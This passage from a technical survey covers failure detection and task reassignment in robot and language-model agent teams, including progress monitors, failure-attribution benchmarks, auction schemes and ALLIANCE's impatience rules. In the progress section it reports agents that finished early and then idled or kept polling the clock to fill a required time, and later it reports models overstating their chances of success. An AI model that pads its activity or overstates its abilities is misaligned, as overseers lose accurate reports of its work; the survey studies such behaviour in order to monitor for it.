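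None of these studies measures how much run times vary when an agent repeats the same task many times. This variation matters because a timeout helps only if a fresh attempt is likely to be faster. If a run is slow because the task is hard, its replacement will time out too. Doubling the timeout after each attempt at least ensures that any task that can finish eventually gets enough time.

Timing individual steps is a better way to detect crashes. In the coding data, 99% of the model's replies took less than 1.4 minutes, and 99% of tool calls took less than 3.6 minutes. A limit of about four minutes per call would catch a hung tool quickly. But a healthy agent that makes several hundred calls would probably exceed it a few times, so exceeding the limit is a better reason to check the agent than to kill it.

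### Measuring progress

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) describes a method that compares how much of a task each robot has done with how much it should have done by then. The method doesn't depend on why a robot is behind, so it can apply to robots with different bodies and sensors. Impatience in ALLIANCE depends on similar evidence, but in this method a central program evaluates it.

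The first step is to define a progress signal $r$ that runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at its completion. For a robot travelling to a destination, $r$ is the distance travelled divided by the planned distance. For a robot working through a list, it is the share of items done. A task with several parts can use a weighted sum of the progress on each part.

A Kalman filter then tracks the signal. This is a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and here it estimates both the progress and its rate, $\dot r$. In the simpler of two versions, it assumes that the rate stays roughly constant, so the prediction for the next moment is

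$$\hat r_{t+1} = r_t + \dot r_t\,\Delta t$$

When a new measurement $y_t$ arrives, the filter corrects its estimate. The difference between measurement and prediction is called the innovation. The detector squares it and divides by the variance $S_t$ that the filter expects:

$$d_t = \frac{(y_t - \hat r_t)^2}{S_t}$$

For a healthy robot, $d_t$ averages about 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. If the filter predicts 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the robot measures 0.36, the innovation is three standard deviations and $d_t$ is 9, which counts as a trigger. Cline and colleagues use a window of 15 measurements to reduce the effect of single bad readings.

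Three further rules deal with cases that this test handles badly:

- A stall gate triggers if the estimated rate stays close to zero for a set number of measurements. Without it, the filter could get used to a robot that has stopped and start predicting no progress, after which the innovations would look normal.
- An uncertainty gate suspends new fault declarations when the filter's own uncertainty grows too large.
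- A robot becomes "suspect" only after several triggers in a row and "faulty" only after more of them. It needs a run of normal measurements to recover its healthy label.

The allocator uses these labels when it assigns tasks. It adds a penalty for giving work to a suspect robot, so it tends to choose a healthy one when one is available. A faulty robot gets a very large penalty or no tasks at all. The allocator also adds a penalty for each change to the existing assignments, which makes it less likely to reshuffle the whole team over one fault.

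Cline and colleagues simulated four robots with three tasks and ten measurements per second. When one robot's measurements became noisier, the detector declared a fault after 11 steps. The only other robot able to do the faulty robot's task was busy, so the allocator switched it to that task and gave its old task to an idle robot. The robots finished all three tasks. The detector took 8 steps to detect a robot with a systematic error in its rate of progress, and about 4 to detect one that had stopped moving. It often missed small faults, detecting 42% of rate errors of size 0.032 and 96% of those of size 0.040.

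Loss of communication delayed detection by tens of steps. With no measurements, the filter can only extend its last prediction, and its uncertainty grows until the gate suspends new failure declarations. This avoids false alarms, but a robot that crashes and falls silent may keep its task, so a team would still need a timeout alongside the detector. Cline and colleagues also list simple progress thresholds among their comparisons but give no numbers for them, so they don't show how much the filter adds to a plain rule such as "no progress for two seconds".

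### Progress in text and code

A language-model agent has no physical distance to its goal, so the team has to choose another measure of progress. The best measures are independent of the agent's own account. For example, the coordinator can count the statements that the proof checker has accepted in a proof project, or the tests that pass in a coding project.

Unlike a robot's position, these counts move in jumps, and they can fall when an agent restructures a program before improving it. An agent may spend hours on one lemma and then finish it in a single step. A simpler test than the filter may suit such work better. If a worker completes lemmas at random, one every 30 minutes on average, its chance of completing none in two hours is $e^{-4}$, or about 2%. A two-hour gap would then be good evidence of trouble, unless the worker has a much harder lemma than usual.

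Activity, such as the number of changed files or tool calls, is easier to record than progress but less informative. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe an agent that was asked to work for 75 seconds, had its answer after about 20, and then kept calling the clock until the time was up. They also examined 49 of Astra's coding and computer-use runs that ended on time, and in 14 of them the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. The users had asked for a fixed working time, which encourages this behaviour, but a monitor that counted running processes or clock calls would have classed these agents as busy.

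Repeated actions are a warning sign, but not a reliable one alone, because successful runs also contain many repeated steps. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) look more specifically for loops in which agents return to the same unresolved objective without making progress. This helped them find the causes of failures after the fact. When they removed the loop analysis, their accuracy in finding the decisive step fell from 50% to 33% on one set of runs and from 33% to 31% on another.

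Detecting trouble during a run is harder. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well monitoring methods could predict failure from the first quarter, half or three-quarters of a run. Each method's score was how often it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On 376 coding runs, a model given only the size of the first quarter scored 0.79. However, that size reveals the length of the whole run, which a live monitor can't know, and the failed runs in this collection were shorter. On 660 customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70 at any stage, even with the complete record.

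A team that does the same kind of work every day may do better by learning from its past failures. Zhang and colleagues' system, EAGER, converts each agent's reasoning into a list of numbers and compares it with stored examples of faulty reasoning. It checks after every agent's turn, which takes about five seconds, and prompts the agent to reconsider if it finds a match. In preliminary tests on three systems, it scored between 74% and 86% on a measure that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. Adding it to a fault-finding system raised the share of correct first answers only from 28.5% to 30.2%. Such a method should work best on failures that resemble earlier ones, and a team on a new project has few earlier failures to compare with.

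### Finding the agent and step responsible

After a team fails, the coordinator still has to work out which agent to replace. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call this problem failure attribution and measure how well automated methods solve it. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. To build the Who&When dataset, three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling 184 failures from 127 systems, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best result for the exact step where the error occurred was 14.2%.

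Later methods are much better. The table shows 2026 results on the two parts of Who&When. The short runs come from automatically assembled teams and average about 9 steps, while the long runs come mostly from one hand-designed team and can exceed 100 steps.

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, tracing how errors spread | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
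| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, scoring a model's internal signals | not reported | 48% | not reported | 34% |

The three direct results come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs. One long run would then change a score by 3.6 points, so the order of the top methods means little. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much older model, and matched the newer ones on short runs. Zhao and colleagues found similar accuracy on all 126 short runs, where GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 picked the right step 45% to 50% of the time.

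The step that looks worst is often not the one that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents made further errors in later steps while trying to recover. A coordinator that replaced whichever agent showed the most errors could easily remove one that was trying to recover from another agent's mistake. The paper's method gives each step an error score, then passes part of that score back to the earlier steps that step depends on.

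Incomplete records also make it harder to find the step that caused a failure. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not everything they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that at least 21% of Who&When's cases can't be diagnosed reliably from outputs alone. On a new set of 220 failures, the same method found the right step in 30% of cases when it had full records, and in 17% when it could see neither the agents' inputs nor the description of the system. Rerunning the team from suspected steps raised the average to 33%. These tests supplied the correct answer to the original task, which a deployed team usually doesn't have. Without that answer, accuracy on the full records fell to 26%.

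Some models' internal activity may also contain information that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open-weight models processing the records. One 7-billion-parameter model identified the right step in at most 14% of short runs when asked directly, compared with 48% for the classifier. The classifier needs labelled failures for training, and the study did not test it on the largest models.

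For reassigning tasks, knowing which agent caused the failure matters more than knowing the step where it happened. If a coordinator replaced whichever agent Opus 5 picked, it would replace the wrong one in about a third of the short runs and a fifth of the long ones. It would also act late, because all these methods examine a run that has already failed. They are more useful for deciding what to change before the next attempt than for rescuing the current one. During a run, a coordinator still has to rely on missed heartbeats, overdue steps and whatever progress it can check itself.

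## Reassigning tasks through a coordinator

Once a coordinator decides that an agent has failed, it must reassign that agent's work. It can give the work to a free agent and leave the other assignments unchanged, or it can recompute the whole allocation. The better choice depends largely on what the agents lose by switching tasks.

### Optimal and greedy assignment

Suppose four agents have three tasks to do, and each agent can take only one. The table gives the minutes each agent would need.

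| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 12 | 7 | 11 |

The allocation with the least total work gives task 1 to B, task 2 to A and task 3 to C. It takes 16 minutes of work and leaves D idle. A coordinator could find it by checking all 24 possible allocations, but with ten agents and ten tasks there are 3.6 million. The Hungarian method finds the optimal allocation without checking every one.

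We can think of the method as a search for prices. Imagine that the coordinator pays a price for each task and an agent's profit is the price minus the minutes it needs. The prices start at 4, 5 and 6, the lowest time in each column. At these prices A breaks even on tasks 1 and 2, C breaks even on task 3, and B and D would lose on every task. A can't do two tasks, so the coordinator raises the prices of tasks 1 and 2 together until another agent breaks even on one of them. This happens at prices of 5 and 6, when B breaks even on task 1. Now B can take task 1, A task 2 and C task 3.

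The final prices also prove that no other allocation is better. They add up to 17, and the total work in any allocation is 17 minus the agents' combined profit. Only A can make a profit at these prices, and it can make at most 1, so the total work must be at least 16 minutes.

A greedy coordinator would start with the smallest number in the table, giving task 1 to A. It would then give task 3 to C and task 2 to D, for a total of 17 minutes. The greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least half of the best total utility. Each greedy choice rules out at most two assignments from the best allocation, one with the same agent and one with the same task. Neither can be worth more than the greedy choice, because the greedy method would have picked it first. The best total is therefore at most twice the greedy total.

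That guarantee doesn't hold when the goal is to minimise total time. If A needs 1 minute for task 1 and 2 minutes for task 2, while B needs 2 minutes for task 1 and 1,000 for task 2, the greedy method produces 1,001 minutes of work, while the best assignment takes 4. A coordinator that minimises time or money therefore has more reason to use the exact method, which takes very little computing for teams of this kind.

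### Repairing the old allocation or solving afresh

Now suppose B fails after 3 minutes and its work is lost. A has 2 minutes left on task 2, and C has 3 minutes left on task 3. If the coordinator notices at once, it can give task 1 to D, the idle agent. That leaves 17 minutes of work in total, of which D does 12.

Solving the problem again gives a different assignment. A moves to task 1, D restarts task 2, and C continues its task. This leaves only 14 minutes of work, even though it discards 3 minutes of A's progress, because D is very slow at task 1.

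Switching tasks can also take a language-model agent extra time. A needs 4 minutes for task 1 if the relevant material is already in its context window, but it may have to reload that material after working on task 2. If reloading takes more than 3 minutes, the repair involves less total work than the fresh solution. The fresh solution can still finish sooner, as in the figures for a 4-minute reload.

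| Plan after B fails | Work left, no reload | Time to finish, no reload | Work left, 4-minute reload | Time to finish, 4-minute reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D does task 1 | 17 | 12 | 17 | 12 |
| A does task 1, D does task 2 | 14 | 7 | 18 | 8 |
| A finishes task 2, then does task 1 | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

The assignment in the last row breaks the rule of one task per agent, and it requires the least work in both cases. The rule makes the problem easy to solve exactly, but a coordinator that applies it after a failure can miss the obvious plan of having a good worker finish its current task and then take the extra one. If agents can queue tasks, the problem becomes one of the harder ones in scheduling, and the coordinator will usually have to accept an approximate solution.

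If reloading takes 4 minutes, a team that pays for computing time would choose the last plan, and a team with a deadline would choose the second. Either way, the coordinator needs an estimate of the reload time, which depends on how well agents save their work.

### Auctions with time-limited contracts

A coordinator seldom starts with a complete table of costs. In an auction, the agents supply the entries themselves. MURDOCH, the robot auction system whose assumptions appeared earlier, allocates each task in five steps:

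1. An auctioneer, which may be a robot or a program acting for a user, announces the task. It addresses the message to the resources the task requires, such as a camera and a laser range finder, and not to named robots. Only robots that currently have those resources receive it.
2. The announcement includes a formula for judging fitness, such as distance from the goal, and each robot works out its own score.
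3. Each robot publishes its score as a bid.
4. After 1.5 seconds the auctioneer closes the auction and gives the best bidder a time-limited contract.
5. The auctioneer monitors progress and periodically offers to renew the contract, and the winner acknowledges each renewal. If the acknowledgement doesn't arrive, or progress is too slow, the auctioneer gives the task to another robot.

A robot whose contract lapses without renewal stops working on the task. This limits duplicated work, since a robot that has lost radio contact will stop without an order. To rule out overlap entirely, the auctioneer must also wait until the old contract has certainly lapsed before it reassigns the task. Language-model agents are poor judges of elapsed time, so the harness should enforce the limit for them, for instance by withdrawing the agent's permission to change shared files.

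MURDOCH reassigns tasks after failures. Gerkey and Matarić tested this by having robots push a large box about 3 metres to a goal. MURDOCH doesn't take a task from a robot that is doing it well to give it to a better one, and in that sense the 2004 classification is right to describe it as a system without reassignment.

Two robots pushed a box that they couldn't see past, so a third robot, the watcher, stood on the other side, measured the box's angle with a laser and auctioned "push left" and "push right" tasks. Each contract lasted 3 seconds. If only one pusher was available, the watcher still offered both tasks, starting with the more urgent. The pusher took the first task, pushed until the box had turned too far, and then won the task at the other end. The watcher therefore needed no special procedure for losing a pusher.

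| Trials | What the researchers did | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 9 of 10 |
| Crash | Switched off one pusher after 1.2 metres | 9 of 10 |
| Stuck robot | Cut the power to one pusher's motors, while it went on communicating and claiming to be fit | 9 of 10 |
| Crash and return | Removed one pusher after 0.6 metres and brought it back after the other had pushed 1.2 metres alone | 9 of 10 |

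In three of the four unsuccessful trials the box turned too far, and in the other the watcher declared the job finished too early, presumably because of sensor noise. One of the failures occurred in the control trials, so the induced faults didn't cause all of them. Nine successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, which is too wide a range to show that losing a robot left the success rate unchanged. Losing a robot did slow the work, because a single robot had to keep changing sides. The stuck robot caused the longest delays because the watcher first had to notice that it was making no progress.

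The stuck robot is the most relevant case for language-model teams. Its bids were false, but a teammate had independent evidence of its progress from a laser. A teammate also had independent evidence in Parker's example of the truck.

### Robots that resell their tasks

In TraderBots, the system Dias and colleagues used in their experiments on message loss, a robot with a partial failure can find its own successor, whereas a failing robot in MURDOCH plays no part in finding one. The robots form an economy in which each earns revenue for completing tasks and pays for the distance it travels. A program called the OpTrader auctions the initial tasks on the operator's behalf, and the robots can then subcontract tasks to one another.

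When a robot detects that it has lost its laser or its gyroscope is giving false readings, it offers the tasks it can no longer do to its teammates, at a loss if necessary. In tests with three robots and 23 places to visit, such a fault raised the average distance travelled from 121 to 140 metres. The teams still completed an average of 22 tasks, compared with 21 in normal runs. The lost capacity evidently led to extra travel rather than unfinished work, though each average covers only three runs.

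A dead robot can't sell its tasks, so the others have to reconstruct its commitments. Each robot keeps a record of the tasks it has awarded and won. When it learns that another robot has died, it looks for tasks it had awarded to that robot and asks the rest of the team whether the dead robot had subcontracted them to anyone. If nobody replies, it takes the tasks back. This can duplicate work, which Dias and colleagues considered better than leaving a task undone.

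The experiments on robot death used three robots and seven tasks, with one or two robots switched off before or during the work. The surviving robots completed all the remaining tasks in every reported case, including those with only one robot left. In two further runs, a "repaired" robot rejoined the team and did part of the remaining work. Each case was run only once, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it does.

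The team waited about 100 seconds before reassigning a dead robot's tasks. The OpTrader treated a robot as possibly dead after losing contact for long enough, then asked the surviving robots to confirm it. Asking other agents would also help a language-model team, but only if those agents have a separate route to the silent one. If all messages pass through one gateway, the other agents will wrongly confirm a death when the network is at fault.

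### Auctioning again after every task

Reconsidering the allocation often also limits the damage from a failure, because bad assignments don't last long. *Repeated Auctions for Robust Task Execution by a Robot Team* (Nanjanath, 2010) presents a method in which every robot coordinates its own tasks. At the start, each robot offers its tasks to the others and hands one over only if another can do it at lower cost. It auctions its remaining tasks again after completing one, or if a task takes over 10 seconds longer than it estimated in its bid.

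Bidders estimate their travel time from a map, and their bids account for tasks they have already won from the same auctioneer. If robots bid on each task as though it were the only one, several may travel a long way to the same cluster of tasks. In a simple simulated layout, the shortest possible routes came to 31.6 metres. The repeated auctions averaged 36.8 metres, and bidding on each task independently averaged 50.5 metres. Most of the gap between the repeated auctions and the optimum came from the route planner, because robots given the best allocation and the same planner averaged 36.9 metres.

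The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For $n$ robots, if $d$ is the total distance in the best allocation, the team's total distance is at most

$$(3n - 2)\,d$$

For three robots, that is seven times the optimum. A one-off sequential auction has a bound of $2nd$, or six times the optimum. The difference allows for cases where the robots keep switching between two almost equally good allocations. The reload time in the four-agent example represents the same waste.

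As in TraderBots, a lost acknowledgement can leave two robots doing the same task. Nanjanath deliberately accepted this duplication so that a lost message would not leave a task without an owner.

Nanjanath compared repeated auctions with a fixed, nearly optimal allocation in a simulated hospital where sliding doors sometimes blocked the rooms. Each run lasted ten minutes, and each result is the average of ten runs with 16 tasks.

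| Doors | Tasks completed, fixed allocation | Tasks completed, repeated auctions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 59% |
| Slow | 41% | 53% |
| Fast | 36% | 51% |

With only six tasks, the results were mixed. In one layout with fast doors, the fixed allocation completed 90% of tasks and the repeated auctions 85%. Waiting for a door to open was sometimes quicker than passing the task to another robot. A coordinator of language-model agents faces a similar choice when a worker is waiting for an overloaded service, since a new worker may join the same queue.

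Nanjanath did not disable any robots in these tests. The results therefore support frequent reallocation as a remedy for delays, but its value after a robot drops out is an inference.

### When the coordinator fails

A coordinator can crash or lose contact, so the robot systems are designed to let another robot take over its job. In MURDOCH, the watcher holds a time-limited contract too. If the watcher fails, the program acting for the user auctions the watcher's job again, or informs the user if no robot is suitable. The box-pushing trials didn't test this. Only one robot had the laser that the job required, and the researchers disabled only pushers.

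In TraderBots, robots that lose contact with the OpTrader continue the tasks they hold. But if only the OpTrader has the full task list, and a robot dies while the OpTrader is cut off, that robot's tasks may remain undone. A task can generally be recovered if the robot or program that created it survives and detects the death, or if a surviving robot held the task at some point. Dias and colleagues suggest giving every robot the full task list when the team must complete every task.

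Each of Nanjanath's robots keeps such a list. A robot that has finished its own work waits for others to hold auctions, and if it hears none, it auctions the unfinished tasks on its list. If communication fails before the robots have shared their tasks, some tasks can remain unknown to the rest of the team.

Starting another copy of a failed language-model coordinator is easy, but the original's plan may exist only in its context window. If the original records every task, assignment and expiry time in a shared database, its replacement can continue from there. The greater danger is replacing a coordinator that was only slow, because two coordinators would then assign the same tasks to different workers.

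Distributed systems commonly guard against this by assigning the coordinator's role for a limited time and numbering each holder. If coordinator 7 stops responding and coordinator 8 takes over, the database rejects any later instruction from number 7. The database can also fail, so engineers usually run several copies and require a majority to agree on who holds the role. Reaching that majority is the agreement problem from the previous section, and it is one reason to keep the record of assignments in well-tested software rather than in another language model.

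### Backups for language-model agents in a simulated home

*DRAMA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested reassignment on language-model agents that control characters in a simulated home and work together to find and handle household objects. The system combines Hungarian assignment with an ordered list of backups for each task.

A scheduler first gives each pairing of agent $i$ and task $j$ a score:

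$$S_{ij} = w_1 v_i - w_2\,\mathrm{dist}(x_i, \hat p_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is the agent's spare capacity, $x_i$ its position, $\hat p_j$ the predicted location of the task, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. A small neural network uses the agents' pooled sightings of objects to predict where an object is likely to be. The scheduler then applies the Hungarian method, entering each agent twice so that it can hold two tasks instead of one. The problem remains easy to solve, but the score ignores the distance between an agent's two tasks.

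For each task, the scheduler also ranks the other agents by score to form a chain. The second agent monitors the first agent's heartbeat and takes over if the first agent fails, the third monitors the second, and so on. Because the replacement has already been chosen for its position and spare capacity, it doesn't have to wait for a new auction.

The main measure was the number of steps the team took to finish all its tasks. When the researchers removed one of four agents partway through, DRAMA took 57.2 steps, compared with 50.2 for a team that kept all four agents and 60.0 for a team that had only three throughout. When the team fell from five agents to three, it took 52.8 steps.

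To measure the effect of the backups, the researchers also ran the system without them.

| Team | Steps with backups | Steps without backups |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents throughout | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| Four agents throughout | 50.2 | 53.4 |
| Four agents falling to three | 57.2 | 60.9 |

The backups saved about 3.6 steps when an agent dropped out, but also about 3.1 steps in a team of four that lost nobody. Most of the saving may therefore have little to do with replacing the lost agent. Conflict rates are better evidence, where a conflict is a step in which several agents did the same thing to the same object. After a dropout, conflicts occurred in 2.6% of steps with backups and 4.4% without. In the stable team of four, the backups were associated with more conflicts, 6.2% compared with 4.6%.

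Of six systems, only DRAMA could complete the job after an agent dropped out. The other five had no way to reassign a lost agent's tasks, so this comparison mainly shows that some way to do so is necessary. To compare speed, Zhao and colleagues gave every system the final goal and the team's current progress. The best competitor then needed 59.3 steps when the team shrank from four agents to three, only about two more than DRAMA.

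The size of the overall gain is unclear. The paper's abstract gives a 7% improvement in running time, its introduction gives 17%, and its results section gives an average reduction of about 4% in steps when the team changes. The tests also used teams of at most five agents, and the only failure they covered was an agent disappearing. No agent got stuck, reported false progress or lost part of its memory, and no test removed the scheduler.

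### Whether a model's bid means anything

DRAMA computes its scores from positions and workloads, which a program can measure. In most software and research tasks, what matters is an agent's chance of success and its likely cost. An auction would have to rely on the agents' own estimates of these, so its value depends on how accurate those estimates are.

Language models generally overestimate their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task, which makes their estimates less useful to a coordinator deciding whether to reassign it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found systematic overconfidence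 in coding agents, and found that a preference for their own work did not explain it.

If every bidder in an auction overstates its chances by the same amount, the best one still wins, but if their biases differ, the auction can pick the wrong one. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested six models and found that their biases differed. Each model read 93 software problems and, for each one, forecast its chance of fixing it and the number of tokens (word fragments) it would process in the attempt.

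| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93% | 81% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 77% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66% | 80% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 75% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 succeeded equally often, but an auction that relied on their bids would strongly favour Gemini. Gemini also underestimated its token use by a factor of about 31. Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than a baseline that used the average success rate for every task. Three of the GPT models were underconfident, so a coordinator can't correct every model by the same amount.

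These models date from late 2025. Newer ones may do better, but Barkan and colleagues found that, outside the Claude family, newer and larger models were generally no better at telling their successes from their failures. The 2026 models that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested were also poor at forecasting how long their tasks would take.

Fradkin and Krishnan tried giving each model a summary of its record on the other problems. The average stated chance of success rose from 73% to 81%, close to the actual rate of 79%. But the forecasts for individual problems were still slightly less accurate than using the average success rate as the forecast for every problem. The summary corrected the models' overall confidence but did little to help them predict which problems they would fail, and an auction depends on those predictions to choose between bidders.

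They also ran live auctions on 50 problems. If a worker failed a problem, the second attempt had to go to a different model. The auction solved 29 problems, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone with two attempts. In a later comparison, the researchers replaced the auction with a central coordinator, a language model that read the problems and chose a worker for each. The coordinator's team solved 27, and a repeat of the auction solved 23. With the summaries of past performance, the auction solved 28.

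The original auction and its repeat used nominally the same set-up, yet their results differed by six problems, so none of these differences establishes a ranking. The results suggest that access to several models may matter more than the bidding. That is a reason to reassign a failed task to a different model where possible, since a copy of the first model is more likely to fail in the same way.

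Correcting bids with outside evidence seems to work better than taking them at face value. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, auctioned the steps of a problem between two models. Each bid has the form

$$b = \hat p^{\,\gamma} - \beta C$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated chance of success, $C$ is a cost based on price and speed, and $\beta$ sets how much cost matters. An exponent $\gamma$ of at most 1 reduces the effect of small differences between high probabilities. The result resembles Gerkey and Matarić's utility, which is also expected quality minus cost.

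The system obtains $\hat p$ by grouping similar tasks and looking up how often a model has succeeded at each level of reported confidence. If a model was right only 60% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, the system treats a report of 90% as about 60%. The table compares auctions, with and without this correction, to the single-model baseline on each test.

| Test | One model | Auction, uncorrected bids | Auction, corrected bids |
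|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five tests with uncorrected bids, but better on all five once the bids were corrected. The improvement over a single model was slight on SciCode, where the records used for correction came from a different kind of programming. It was largest on SPIQA, because one model was better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it.

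The auction accounts for only part of these gains. On MMLU-Pro, dividing the problem into steps raised one model's score to 70.0% without an auction. Adding the auction raised it to 70.7%, and adding feedback about which answers were correct raised it to 71.9%. The auction may therefore have added less than one percentage point in normal use.

A coordinator can also ask agents to bid with a short plan, which is more informative than a number. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), all the agents, including the bidder, judge each plan, and a learned formula combines their judgements with the estimated cost. Removing the bidder's own judgement made the results worse, so self-assessment can help when it is combined with other agents' assessments.

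Bids are likely to be even less useful in a team of copies of one model, since the copies differ mainly in what they have read. A coordinator can often get that information from its own log of which files each agent has opened. Estimating costs from that log and from past success rates would probably work better than asking every agent how confident it is.

### Language models that delegate to classical methods

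If language models are unreliable at estimating costs but good at interpreting a loosely worded job, a team can split the coordinator's work between a language model and conventional programs. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model decides what needs doing and the programs decide which robot does it.

Drones and ground robots have to find people in a simulated city with a spreading fire and escort them to safety. At each decision, the model receives an updated summary of the situation. It assigns some drones to an established search protocol, which then directs them without the model's help. For the other robots, it lists tasks and specifies which must come before others. A program rejects tasks that refer to places not on the map or that depend on one another in a circle.

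A linear program then assigns the available tasks to the ground robots to minimise total time, with at most one task per robot. For this kind of problem, it finds the same optimum as the Hungarian method. The program runs again whenever the model updates the plan, for example when a robot reports that it can't complete its task. A penalty for switching prevents a robot from abandoning its work for a marginal gain. The penalty serves the same purpose as A's reload time in the four-agent example, and a coding team could set it by measuring how long agents spend reading before they can start a new task.

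The system rescued 98% of the people, compared with 89% for the best competing design, and used about a sixth as many tokens. Mendoza and colleagues also tested it without the search protocol, so the model had to plan the search routes itself. Rescues fell to 93%, and the model needed almost twice as many calls and more than twice as many tokens. But the people who were rescued reached safety sooner, after an average of 82 time steps instead of 102.

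The situation summary seems to have mattered more than the delegation. When the model received its full decision history instead, it rescued only 83% of the people. A coordinator that works from a short, current record is also easier to replace after a crash, because its successor can read the same record.

Each result averages only five simulated runs, and no robot dropped out in any of them. The design should make such a loss fairly easy to handle, since the linear program can leave the missing robot out the next time it runs. But only failed tasks, finished tasks and changes to the map trigger a new plan. A robot that dropped out without reporting a failure might cause none of these events, so the system would also need a heartbeat or a time-limited contract.

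## Reassigning tasks without a coordinator

In a team without a coordinator, each agent decides what to do next from what it observes and what its teammates report, so no single failure stops the allocation of work. But two agents may choose the same task, so they need a rule for resolving conflicts. Agents can watch one another and step in when a task isn't getting done, or they can compare bids until they agree.

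### Impatience and acquiescence

ALLIANCE uses the first approach. Each robot broadcasts its current activity at a fixed rate, and its teammates are free to ignore the broadcasts. The robots never negotiate. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation* (Parker, 1994) describes how a robot uses these broadcasts and its own observations to choose a task.

For each kind of work it can do, a robot keeps a number called its motivation. The number starts at zero, and when it reaches a threshold $\theta$ the robot begins that work. At each time step, robot $i$ updates its motivation for task $j$:

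$$m_{ij}(t) = \left[\,m_{ij}(t-1) + I_{ij}(t)\,\right] \times F_{ij}(t) \times S_{ij}(t) \times R_{ij}(t) \times A_{ij}(t)$$

The motivation grows by the impatience term $I$ at each step. The other four terms are each 0 or 1, and if any of them is 0, the motivation resets to zero.

| Term | Name | Equals 0 when |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | Sensory feedback | The task is finished, or nobody can do it yet |
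| $S$ | Activity suppression | The robot is busy with another task |
| $R$ | Impatience reset | The robot has just heard, for the first time, that a particular teammate is doing the task |
| $A$ | Acquiescence | The robot decides to give the task up |

Impatience has a fast rate and a slow rate. The fast rate applies when the robot knows of no teammate doing the task. The slow rate applies while a teammate is doing it, provided the teammate has broadcast about the task within a silence limit $\tau$ and its first such broadcast is no older than a patience limit $\phi$. Once either limit passes, the robot returns to the fast rate.

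Acquiescence also has two time limits. After the first, a robot yields its task if a teammate has started on it. After the second, it gives the task up even if no teammate has taken it up, which lets a robot with a broken gripper try a task it can still do.

The feedback term sometimes comes from a robot's memory instead of a physical sensor. No sensor can detect that the team has located a chemical spill, so each robot stores a flag and changes it when it finds the spill or hears that a teammate has. A false announcement would therefore set $F$ to zero in every robot that heard it, and none of them would look for the spill. ALLIANCE tolerates false claims to be working on a task much better than false claims to have finished it.

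A teammate can reset a robot's motivation only once for each task, which gives that teammate one fair chance to do the task. If every broadcast reset it, a robot stuck against a wall could keep the other robots' motivation near zero by announcing its activity every few seconds, and none of them would ever replace it.

This rule depends on stable identities. If a harness restarts a stuck language-model agent under a new name, the others will treat it as a new teammate and reset their motivation again. Repeated restarts could postpone a takeover indefinitely. A team that copies this rule should keep the old name for a restarted agent, or count attempts by task instead of by agent.

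### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is 100, the slow rate is 2 per minute and the fast rate is 20 per minute. The patience limit is 50 minutes and the silence limit is 5 minutes. A teammate starts a task at minute 0, which resets the watching robot's motivation to zero.

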